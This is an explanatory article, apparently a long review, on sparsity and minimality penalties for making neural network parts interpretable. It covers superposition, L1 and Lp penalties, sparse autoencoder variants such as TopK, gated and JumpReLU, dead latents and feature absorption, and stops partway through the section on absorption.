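# Sparsity and minimality penalties for making neural network components interpretable

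## Why few and simple parts should make a network easier to understand

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network has learned and which of its numbers carry that algorithm out. To do this, they need parts small enough to study one at a time, but a trained network does not come with a list of them. One way to get such a list is to rewrite the network as a collection of candidate parts and add a sparsity or minimality penalty to the training loss (the number that training drives down). The penalty grows with the number of parts in use on each input, or with the complexity of each part. Researchers hope that people can understand the resulting parts.

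A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of *weights*, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Each entry in a layer's list of results is a *neuron*, and its value for a given input is its *activation*. A layer with d neurons therefore places every input at a point in a d-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls activation space. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). They alternate layers of this kind, called MLP layers, with attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

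### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons are the obvious candidates for parts, and some have one clear function. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and gives seven separate arguments for that reading. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and nothing that cats and cars have in common. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues, who counted an average of 3.6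 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

Mixed neurons make it hard to study any part of a network in isolation. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider those separately. Bricken and colleagues argue more generally that the space of a network's possible internal states grows exponentially with its size, so the only workable approach they see is to split that space into independent pieces that people can understand on their own.

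Recent work suggests that researchers may have dismissed neurons too quickly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's behaviour can be explained as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders. (A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a wide two-layer network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units, called latents.) About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Some latents in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, also closely match a single neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines 13 open-source transcoders and finds that these latents account for over half of all latent activity in late layers. Plain neurons are therefore a serious baseline for any penalty-based method,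 though each neuron has several patterns on average, so there are still many to separate.

### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean", and researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A layer with d neurons can have at most d perpendicular directions. If it represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, and most neurons will then contribute to several features.

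*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a network small enough to draw. Five input features of unequal importance pass through a two-dimensional layer, and the network is trained to recover all five. When every feature is always present, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

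Packing features tightly into a network causes fewer errors when the features are rarer. For example, five features can be represented in two dimensions by directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its own reading is 1, but its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two features read −0.81. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. ReLU removes the negative ones and a bias of −0.31 removes the rest, which leaves only feature 1, somewhat weakened. Slightly longer vectors make up the loss. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, however, their sum points exactly along feature 2, with length 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 2 has a positive reading, although it is absent. If the five features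 occur independently, two or more of them coincide on 26% of inputs when each is absent 80% of the time, and on 8% when each is absent 90% of the time.

High-dimensional layers have room for far more features than this one, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculated how many features can be active at once before the readout fails, in a simplified model where each feature is either on or off. With n well-spread feature directions in d dimensions, the network can recover nearly every random combination of up to about d/log n active features. If every possible combination must be recoverable, the limit falls to around the square root of d, even with the best-spread directions.

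Neurons can also come to respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.82 if the neuron fires on only one feature and about 0.69 if it fires on two, so training favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. They also found mixed neurons when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time.

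The pentagon also shows why it is hard to recover features from a layer's activations. An activation of length 0.62 along direction 2 could come from feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, from features 1 and 3 at full strength, or from any number of other mixtures, and the activation alone doesn't determine which. Choosing the explanation with the fewest active features resolves the ambiguity, and this choice will usually be right if features are rarely active together.

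### The loss, and three ways to count

Nearly every method in this field turns that preference into a training objective of the same form:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity cost

The reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt activations or outputs are from the originals. The coefficient λ sets how much error a researcher will accept in exchange for fewer active units. At λ = 0 the loss does not favour sparse solutions, and if λ is very large the loss is lowest when every unit is off. The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues approximate each activation vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of latent directions. The error is the mean squared difference from the original activation, and the sparsity penalty is the sum of the latents' sizes.

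There are three common sparsity penalties for a list of numbers. *L0* is the number of nonzero entries. *L1* is the sum of the entries' absolute values. *Lp* is the sum of the absolute values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. (Mathematicians usually also take a root of the sum, but these penalties leave it out.) The table gives all three for the vector (4, 0, 1, 0.25), with p = ½, and shows how they change if the smallest nonzero entry goes to zero or if every entry halves.

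| Cost | (4, 0, 1, 0.25) | Smallest entry removed | Every entry halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| L1 | 5.25 | 5 | 2.63 |
| Lp, p = ½ | 3.5 | 3 | 2.47 |

L0, the count of nonzero numbers, is the quantity people care about, but gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Gradient descent nudges each number in whichever direction lowers the loss, so it needs a slope to follow. Moving a number from 0.25 to 0.24 does not change the count, so the slope there is zero. The same is true everywhere except at zero, where the count jumps and has no slope. One way round this is to use a substitute slope. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train on/off switches by keeping the hard step when they run the network and using the slope of a smooth curve when they compute gradients.

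It is more common to penalise L1 or Lp instead. L1 has the same slope at every positive value, so it pushes small and large entries down equally. As the last column of the table shows, halving every entry halves the L1 penalty without switching anything off. This leads to systematic underestimates, known as shrinkage. With p = ½, the push is four times as strong on the entry of 0.25 as on the entry of 4, and as p approaches zero, the penalty approaches the number of nonzero entries. But for p below 1, the slope grows without limit as an entry approaches zero, which makes optimisation harder.

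Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, note that researchers want parts that people can understand, but use sparsity as a proxy because human ratings are slow to collect and have no gradient. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, L1 therefore stands in for L0, which itself stands in for human understanding.

### The shortest account that still works

The usual argument that fewer active units are easier to understand rests on the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best account of a network is the shortest one that still reproduces it. Ayonrinde and colleagues explain this by imagining that you use an SAE to send a set of activations to a friend. You send the decoder once, and then for each token a list of which latents are active and how strongly. With L0 active latents out of a dictionary of D, and B bits of precision for each strength, each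 token takes about L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three descriptions of one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. An SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on each token, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The third description uses a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token input, so only one latent is active at a time. This is the lowest possible L0, but identifying the active latent takes so many bits that the total is about 2,006 by their formula. (They report 13,993, which comes from multiplying two terms that their formula adds.) The decoder for this dictionary would also be impossibly large. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because it recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions lose nothing.

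The sparsest description is therefore not always the shortest. Ayonrinde and colleagues also found this when they compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The shortest description used latents that look like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs learned something close to whole digits from the dataset, and denser ones learned small spots. In image models, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) gets the shortest descriptions from blocks of two to four dimensions that switch on together, rather than from single directions.

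The evidence that short descriptions are also easy to understand is weaker. Bricken and colleagues tried to choose among their SAEs by total information but gave up because the measure did not generally match how interpretable they found the latents. SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than much sparser ones just by reconstructing more accurately.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the principle to a network's weights. They split the weights into *parameter components*, vectors that add up to the original weights, and looked for the shortest description of the components used on each input, with a formula much like the one for SAEs. This method aims for *minimality*, which means that each input needs as few components as possible, and *simplicity*, which means that each component contains as little computational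 machinery as possible.

Minimality alone is trivial to satisfy by keeping the whole network as one component, as Sharkey, a co-author of the method, told Filan in the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. That component adds up to the original weights and every input needs exactly one part, but nobody has learned anything about the network. Simplicity alone is just as easy to satisfy by making every individual weight a component. Each part is then as simple as possible, but a typical input needs an enormous number of them. Braun and colleagues similarly object that describing a network neuron by neuron is perfectly accurate but needlessly long.

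*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more troubling cheat. For each training example, one makes up a small component that produces the right output on that example and calls it unused everywhere else. A last component, supposedly never used, makes the total match the original weights. The result is a lookup table that looks minimal and simple because each training input needs only one small component. One could build it without looking inside the network, and it would not work on new inputs.

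Counting parts per input misses this, because it ignores the length of the full list of parts. Filan raised much the same worry in the interview, asking what pushes the method to share parts between inputs if one uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6. Sharkey agreed that the goal is to minimise the total, and answered that training on many inputs pulls the components towards machinery that the network reuses. This assumes that such machinery exists. Bushnaq and colleagues add a stricter requirement, that the output must stay the same whichever unneeded components remain switched on. The lookup table fails this requirement because its made-up components interfere with each other. Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a principled measure of how simple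 a component is.

### Where to put the penalty

Anyone using these ideas has to choose what the penalty should act on. The most established option is to penalise units that describe activations, as SAEs and transcoders do. This works on existing networks but leaves the weights unexplained. In Sharkey's terms, it describes the results of the computations more than the computations themselves.

Parameter decomposition instead applies the penalty to pieces of the trained weights. Bushnaq and colleagues have used it on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Their method can trace which pieces influence which others, but it cannot yet replace the network with an explicit algorithm. So far, it leaves mostly unexplained how the pieces combine at the network's nonlinear steps, where their experiments are only preliminary.

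The remaining option is to train the network itself to be sparse. Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and force more and more of its weights to zero during training, until only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero in their sparsest models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the surviving weights in such models can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary dense models. However, these networks are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Apart from some preliminary attempts to link a sparse model to a dense one, the approach also does not explain the networks people already use.

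## Limiting how many units a sparse autoencoder uses

A sparse autoencoder consists of an *encoder*, which turns an activation vector x into a list of latent values f, and a *decoder*, which turns that list back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each latent has one row of W_enc, the direction it reads, and one column of W_dec, the direction it writes. The number that the encoder computes for a latent before the ReLU is its *pre-activation*. The latent is active on an input if its value after the ReLU is above zero. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders in 2023 with a loss of this form:

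loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Latent values are never negative, so their sum is the L1 penalty. The researcher sets the penalty's coefficient, λ, by hand and finds out the resulting L0, the average number of latents active per input, only by training the autoencoder.

This loss can be lowered without making the latents any sparser. If you divide a latent's encoder weights and bias by 10 and multiply its decoder column by 10, the reconstruction stays the same but that latent's penalty falls to a tenth. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by resetting every decoder column to length 1 after each training step. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses a later fix by Conerly and colleagues, which multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder column inside the penalty, so this rescaling no longer changes the penalty.

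The ReLU causes a different difficulty. Its slope is zero for negative inputs, so when a latent is off, small changes to its weights do not change the loss, and gradient descent does not update those weights. A latent therefore learns only from inputs that switch it on. A latent that no input switches on gets no gradient and cannot recover by itself, and researchers call it *dead*. Most of the constraints below share this problem, because they leave most latents off on any one input.

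### Why an L1 penalty gives low readings

Take a single latent whose decoder column has length 1, and suppose the feature it stands for is present at strength x. If the latent takes the value a, the loss is

(x − a)² + λa

The loss (x − a)² + λa has slope −2(x − a) + λ with respect to a, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at a = 0.8, where it is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. The correct value, a = 1, gives a loss of 0.40. Training therefore settles on 0.8, even though a = 1 would reconstruct x perfectly.

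The same quantity, λ/2, is also the threshold below which the latent stays off. In this example, features weaker than 0.2 disappear and every stronger feature is reduced by 0.2. A feature of strength 5 gets an activation of 4.8, which is 4% too low, but one of strength 0.3 gets 0.1, which is two-thirds too low. Raising λ removes more weak activations, but it also increases the error in the remaining ones by as much as it raises the threshold.

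*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a 2024 post by Wright and Sharkey, drew attention to this effect as a reason why autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. The post gives an example of how much such errors can matter. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70m, a small language model, with an autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 25 is as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens.)

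One way to check a trained autoencoder for shrinkage is to freeze the decoder and the set of active latents, then search for the latent values that give the lowest reconstruction error. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the values rose on average in autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions, and refitting raised the L1 autoencoder's values by 22.5%.

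The other check, from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), needs no refitting. It divides the average of ‖x̂‖² by the average of x̂ · x. The ratio is 1 if the reconstructions have the right scale and below 1 if they are too short. In the one-latent example, it is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the ratio for L1 autoencoders falls further below 1 as λ grows.

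Scaling up the latents after L1 training fixes only part of the problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an L1 autoencoder and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to their own method, described below. The L1 penalty seems to lead to worse directions as well as smaller values, and rescaling cannot fix the directions.

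### Lowering p during training

For the latent above, still with x = 1 and λ = 0.4, an Lp penalty of λa^0.2 gives a best value of about 0.96, compared with 0.8 under L1. But the penalty is so steep near zero that if the latent's current value is below about 0.018, the penalty pushes it down more strongly than the reconstruction error pushes it up. Gradient descent then drives the latent to zero, although the correct value is 1.

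Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, saw training get stuck in this general way when they started with a low p. Their remedy, *p-annealing*, starts with p = 1, holds it there for a while, and then lowers it steadily to 0.2 by the end of training. By the time p is low enough for training to get stuck, the latents should already be near good values.

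Lowering p also changes the size of the penalty. A value of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the sum at p = 1 but about 0.4 at p = 0.2. With a constant λ, Karvonen and colleagues found that the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a fixed p. They therefore rescale λ whenever p changes:

new λ = old λ × (Σ f^(old p)) / (Σ f^(new p))

They take both sums over the latent values from recent batches, so the total penalty stays about the same from one step to the next. The researcher still has to choose the starting λ, the final p and the point at which p begins to fall.

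Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. For these games, researchers can list features that the network plausibly represents, such as "there is a knight on f3", and check how well the best single latent detects each one. Autoencoders trained with p-annealing beat those trained with a constant L1 penalty and scored about as well as gated autoencoders, which take more compute to train. On the chess model, though, gated autoencoders did better on one standard measure, which is how much the model's predictions worsen when an autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations.

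### Fixing the number of active latents

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their *TopK* autoencoders, which adapt a 2013 method by Makhzani and Frey, keep the k largest pre-activations on each input and set the rest to zero. The researcher chooses k, so L0 is known in advance, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. In the one-latent example, the loss for an active latent is now (x − a)², which is smallest when a = x, so there is no shrinkage. The refitting test confirmed this in Bal's toy network, where it changed the TopK autoencoder's values by only −0.05%.

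TopK also improves reconstruction. With about nine active latents, Bal's TopK autoencoder had an error of 0.0006, while the nearest L1 autoencoders, with 7.9 and 10.7 active latents, had errors of 0.0052 and 0.0033. On GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave lower error than L1 at equal L0, and that its advantage grew with the number of latents. TopK also seems to remove some spurious weak activations. When they fitted simple token patterns to each latent, the patterns for TopK latents matched over 1.5 times as large a share of activations as those for L1 latents, with only slightly more false positives.

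In a TopK autoencoder, only the k latents with the largest activations receive a gradient from the main loss. A latent that repeatedly falls outside the top k stops learning and becomes "dead", meaning it no longer activates. TopK autoencoders can also become too specialised to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues let trained autoencoders use more than k latents, the reconstruction error fell slightly at first but then rose substantially. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with 4k active latents and given an eighth of the main loss's weight, fixed this but slightly increased the error at k.

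TopK's main drawback is that it gives every input the same number of latents. Suppose k = 2, and four latents with perpendicular directions have pre-activations (5, 4, 3, 0.5) on one input and (6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) on another. TopK drops a latent of strength 3 from the first input but keeps one of strength 0.4 on the second. If the pre-activations are the correct strengths, the squared errors across both inputs total 9.35. Keeping the four largest values across both inputs would cut this to 0.51 with the same average number of active latents.

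In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the n × k largest values in a batch of n inputs, wherever they occur. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of a penalty for each active latent. TopK in effect sets a separate penalty for every input, at the level that leaves k latents active. BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch, so an input with more to explain can use more latents.

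One of Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoders activated between one and over 80 latents per input. Most inputs with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and it harmed the models' predictions less. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether its latents were easier to understand.

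With BatchTopK, whether a latent is active on one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, which would be awkward after training, when people want to study a single text. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest value kept in each of many training batches and use that average as a fixed threshold after training. The number of active latents on new text can then differ from k. BatchTopK also compares unscaled values across inputs, so an input with an unusually long activation vector tends to get more active latents, leaving fewer for the others, unless the researcher first rescales the vectors.

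### Learning a threshold

A latent's value has two jobs: it shows whether a feature is present, and how strongly. L1 needs to act only on the first, but it distorts the second. *Gated* autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in the paper on shrinkage cited above, compute the two separately:

fᵢ = mᵢ if gᵢ > 0, and otherwise 0

Here g is a list of gate pre-activations, and m is a list of magnitudes from an ordinary ReLU encoder. To save parameters, the gate and magnitude of each latent use the same encoder direction and differ only in scale and bias. In the full design, each latent needs two more parameters than in an ordinary autoencoder.

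The gate is an on/off step, so it has no useful slope, and the reconstruction error cannot train it directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train it through two extra terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The middle term is an L1 penalty on the gates. The last term measures the error when the decoder reconstructs x from the positive gate values alone, which trains the gates to open when a feature is present. Its gradients do not reach the decoder. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let them through, performance fell, which supports the idea that the L1 penalty does harm when it affects more than feature detection.

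Gated autoencoders passed the shrinkage check with a ratio of about 1. At many places in models of up to seven billion parameters, they needed half as many active latents as L1 autoencoders for a similar effect on the model's predictions. Human raters who did not know which method had produced each latent found latents from both methods about equally interpretable. The ratings slightly favoured the gated latents, but the difference was inconclusive (p = 0.06). The extra decoder run raises the compute per training step by 50%, and researchers still have to find a suitable λ by trial and error.

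With its shared directions, a gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary one with a *JumpReLU*, a function that leaves numbers above a threshold θ unchanged and replaces the rest with zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use this function directly, with a separate learned threshold for each latent, and penalise the L0 count itself:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

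In the one-latent example, the loss is λ if the latent stays on at its correct value and x² if it is turned off. The latent should therefore be on when x is above √λ, or about 0.63 for λ = 0.4, and a feature of strength 1 gives a latent value of exactly 1. Unlike L1, this penalty does not shift the values above the cutoff.

The threshold θ takes some care to train because the loss on a single input has no slope with respect to it. The loss averaged over many inputs does change smoothly, because raising θ slightly switches the latent off on the few inputs where its pre-activation is just above the threshold. On each of those inputs, the sparsity penalty falls by λ, but the reconstruction usually becomes less accurate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the net effect from inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around θ. Too narrow a window contains few inputs and makes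 the estimate noisy, while too wide a window biases it. After scaling the activations to an average squared length of 1, they found that a width of 0.001 worked across the models and layers they tried.

The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights learn only from the reconstruction error, as in TopK. The L0 penalty also lets researchers aim for a particular L0. Replacing it with λ(L0/target − 1)² produced autoencoders close to the requested count, with about the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. With the ordinary penalty, researchers must train several autoencoders with different λ and choose the one with the closest L0. Bussmann and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of compute and has led to comparisons between autoencoders with noticeably different L0.

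JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders have a few latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. In the JumpReLU experiments, they made up less than 0.06% of latents, or under 80 in an autoencoder with 131,000. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that changing the loss could remove them, but warn that this might also lose some of the gain in accuracy.

The thresholding methods are hard to rank. Gao and colleagues found TopK best overall, while *Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat it on Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had the lower reconstruction error, but JumpReLU did less harm to the model's predictions except at the lowest L0. Each group found its own method as good as or better than the competing methods. The thresholding methods beat a plain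 L1 penalty much more consistently than they beat one another.

### Latents that never switch on

Dead latents waste memory and compute, and leave the autoencoder fewer directions for reconstructing its input. They can be very common in large autoencoders. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and they cite an autoencoder by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

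The oldest remedy is *resampling*, which Bricken and colleagues used. They paused training from time to time to give dead latents new starting weights. Even with resampling, gated autoencoders with the original loss had around 40% dead latents at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Switching to the penalty weighted by decoder length made resampling unnecessary there.

Gao and colleagues found two other measures effective. They start training with each latent's encoder and decoder directions the same, and they add an *auxiliary loss* whose gradients train dead latents to reconstruct what the active latents miss. The 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations produce an estimate ê of the error left by the active latents, e = x − x̂, and the training loss includes ‖e − ê‖² multiplied by a small coefficient, usually 1/32. This term adds about 10% to the compute. With both measures, only 7% of latents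 were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on activations from GPT-4.

Recent experiments show that the auxiliary loss greatly reduces the number of dead latents. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, a 2026 paper on autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, between 61% and 83% of latents died without the loss at the three layers tested, and almost none died with it. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 9,216 latents on text embeddings, vectors that search systems use to compare texts. At k = 64, the auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. Raising k to 256 without the loss also lowered the average, to 374, because more latents are then active on each input.

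The auxiliary loss can fail to revive dead latents. Some implementations apply a ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations, so latents with negative pre-activations get no gradient from the auxiliary loss either. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces this ReLU with a function that keeps a small slope below zero, and confirms in an artificial test that such latents then receive a gradient. On artificial data with known features, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found dead latents in BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 15, even with the auxiliary loss. These latents fired occasionally, but rarely enough to count as dead.

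Learned thresholds can also make training unstable. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant of the gated design whose training collapsed at one layer of SmolLM3-3B because of an instability in the learned thresholds that entered through the dead latents. Changing the warm-up schedule or the weight of the auxiliary loss did not help, but resetting the thresholds of resampled latents suppressed the collapse.

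Percentages of dead latents are often not comparable across papers because the definition of "dead" varies. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a threshold of 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral. A latent that fires rarely may count as dead under one definition but not another.

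Brzozowski and Chung try to prevent dead latents instead of reviving them. They measured the dot product between the direction each latent reads and the direction it writes, and found two clusters in autoencoders of several kinds, one near 1 and one near 0. Latents near 0 were less likely to turn up in a second autoencoder and tended to get lower interpretability scores from a language model. *Aligned training* fixes the product at exactly 1 for every latent. If dᵢ is the latent's decoder column and Aᵢ is a freely trainable vector, the encoder row is

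Aᵢ + ((1 − Aᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²) dᵢ

The dot product of this with dᵢ is 1, whatever Aᵢ is. So if the activation is s times a latent's decoder direction, the encoder gives that latent a value of s, apart from the biases. The latent can still respond to other directions, which it could not do if the encoder row had to be a copy of the decoder column. Requiring an exact copy also reduced dead latents in their tests, but it made reconstructions worse.

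They combined aligned training with p-annealing on Pythia-160M, using autoencoders with 4,096 latents and three random seeds. With p-annealing alone, about 73% of latents were alive, leaving roughly 1,100 dead. Adding aligned training kept nearly all latents alive at every sparsity level and raised the *explained variance* at most levels. Explained variance is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared distance of the activations from their mean, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. At the highest sparsity levels, however, p-annealing alone preserved the model's predictions slightly better.

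Ordinary L1 autoencoders of the same size had about 20% dead latents, so p-annealing appears to have made the problem somewhat worse. The trap near zero could explain this, though Brzozowski and Chung did not test that explanation. Aligned training also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders. It needs no auxiliary loss and has no setting to tune, but the evidence so far comes from two fairly small language models.

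### What researchers use now

Recent papers often fix the number of active latents, per input or on average, and add some protection against dead latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its autoencoders with BatchTopK, then switches to a fixed threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the same switch. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies BatchTopK with k = 64 to a network that designs molecules, and resamples at most 2% of latents every ten passes through the data. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies the idea to transcoders, sharing one budget of active latents among all the layers of a network. The older auxiliary loss is still used with little change. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) keeps its weight of 1/32 and limit of 10 million activations,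 and reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

Fixing the count lets researchers compare autoencoders at equal L0 without first searching for the right λ. They still have to choose L0, and a poor choice can produce misleading latents even when the reconstruction looks good. The table lists the more immediate faults of each constraint and how to recognise them.

| Constraint | Set by hand | Typical fault | Visible symptom |
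|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ | Shrinkage | Latent values rise when refitted; reconstructions are too short |
| Lp with p lowered | Starting λ, final p, schedule | Latents get trapped at zero | Many latents are dead by the end of training |
| TopK | k for each input | Same count for easy and hard inputs | Weak latents are active on inputs with little information |
| BatchTopK | Average k | Selection depends on the batch during training | Average L0 on new text differs from k |
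| Gated | λ | Gates need an extra loss and can die | Each training step takes 50% more compute; many latents may be dead |
| JumpReLU | λ, starting threshold, window width | L0 is hard to predict; some latents fire too often | L0 misses the intended value; a few latents are active on over 10% of tokens |

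## How a sparsity target can produce the wrong features

An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error and a low L0 even if its latents don't match the features the network represents. This is hard to check on a real network because those features are unknown, so researchers also train autoencoders on artificial activations built from features they chose. In several of these experiments, the correct latents have a higher loss than incorrect ones, and training moves away from the correct latents even when it starts with them.

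### Absorption

Suppose that 50% of inputs have the feature "starts with S" and 10% have the feature "is the word *short*". Every input with the special feature also has the general one. Both features have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, g for the general feature and s for the special one. If each has its own latent, 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 latents are active on average. The two latents could also divide the work like this:

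| Latent | Direction it reads | Direction it writes | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | g − s | g | 40% of inputs |
| Special | s | g + s | 10% of inputs |

On the word "short", the activation is g + s. The general latent has value 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off, while the special latent has value 1 and adds g + s to the reconstruction. On other words that start with S, the general latent has value 1 and adds g. The reconstruction is still perfect, but now only 0.5 latents are active on average. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. The general "starts with S" latent has an exception that nobody would guess from its behaviour on other words.

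Training can reach this solution gradually. If the general latent reads g − δs and the special latent writes δg + s, the reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1. The sum of the latent values averages 0.1 × (2 − δ) + 0.4, which falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.5 as δ rises, so an L1 penalty always pushes towards more absorption. (If decoder columns must have length 1, the special latent's value rises to √2 and the average ends at 0.54, still below 0.6.) If the number of active latents is fixed instead of penalised, absorption improves the reconstruction by freeing a place for another latent. Aligned training would not prevent absorption either, because both latents in the table already have a dot product of 1 between the directions they read and write.

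Chanin and colleagues confirmed this using four perpendicular features and an L1 autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature and left the two unrelated ones intact. A BatchTopK autoencoder did the same in a slightly larger test. Partial absorption occurred even when the more specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, with the general latent's activation at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

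"A is for Absorption" looks for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. It prompts Gemma-2-2B to name a word's first letter and trains a *probe* (a linear classifier fitted to labelled activations) for each letter. It then finds the latent closest to each probe in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. Both are scored with F1, which combines precision (how often a detector is right when it fires) and recall (what share of the true cases it catches). No autoencoder's latents scored as high as the probes.

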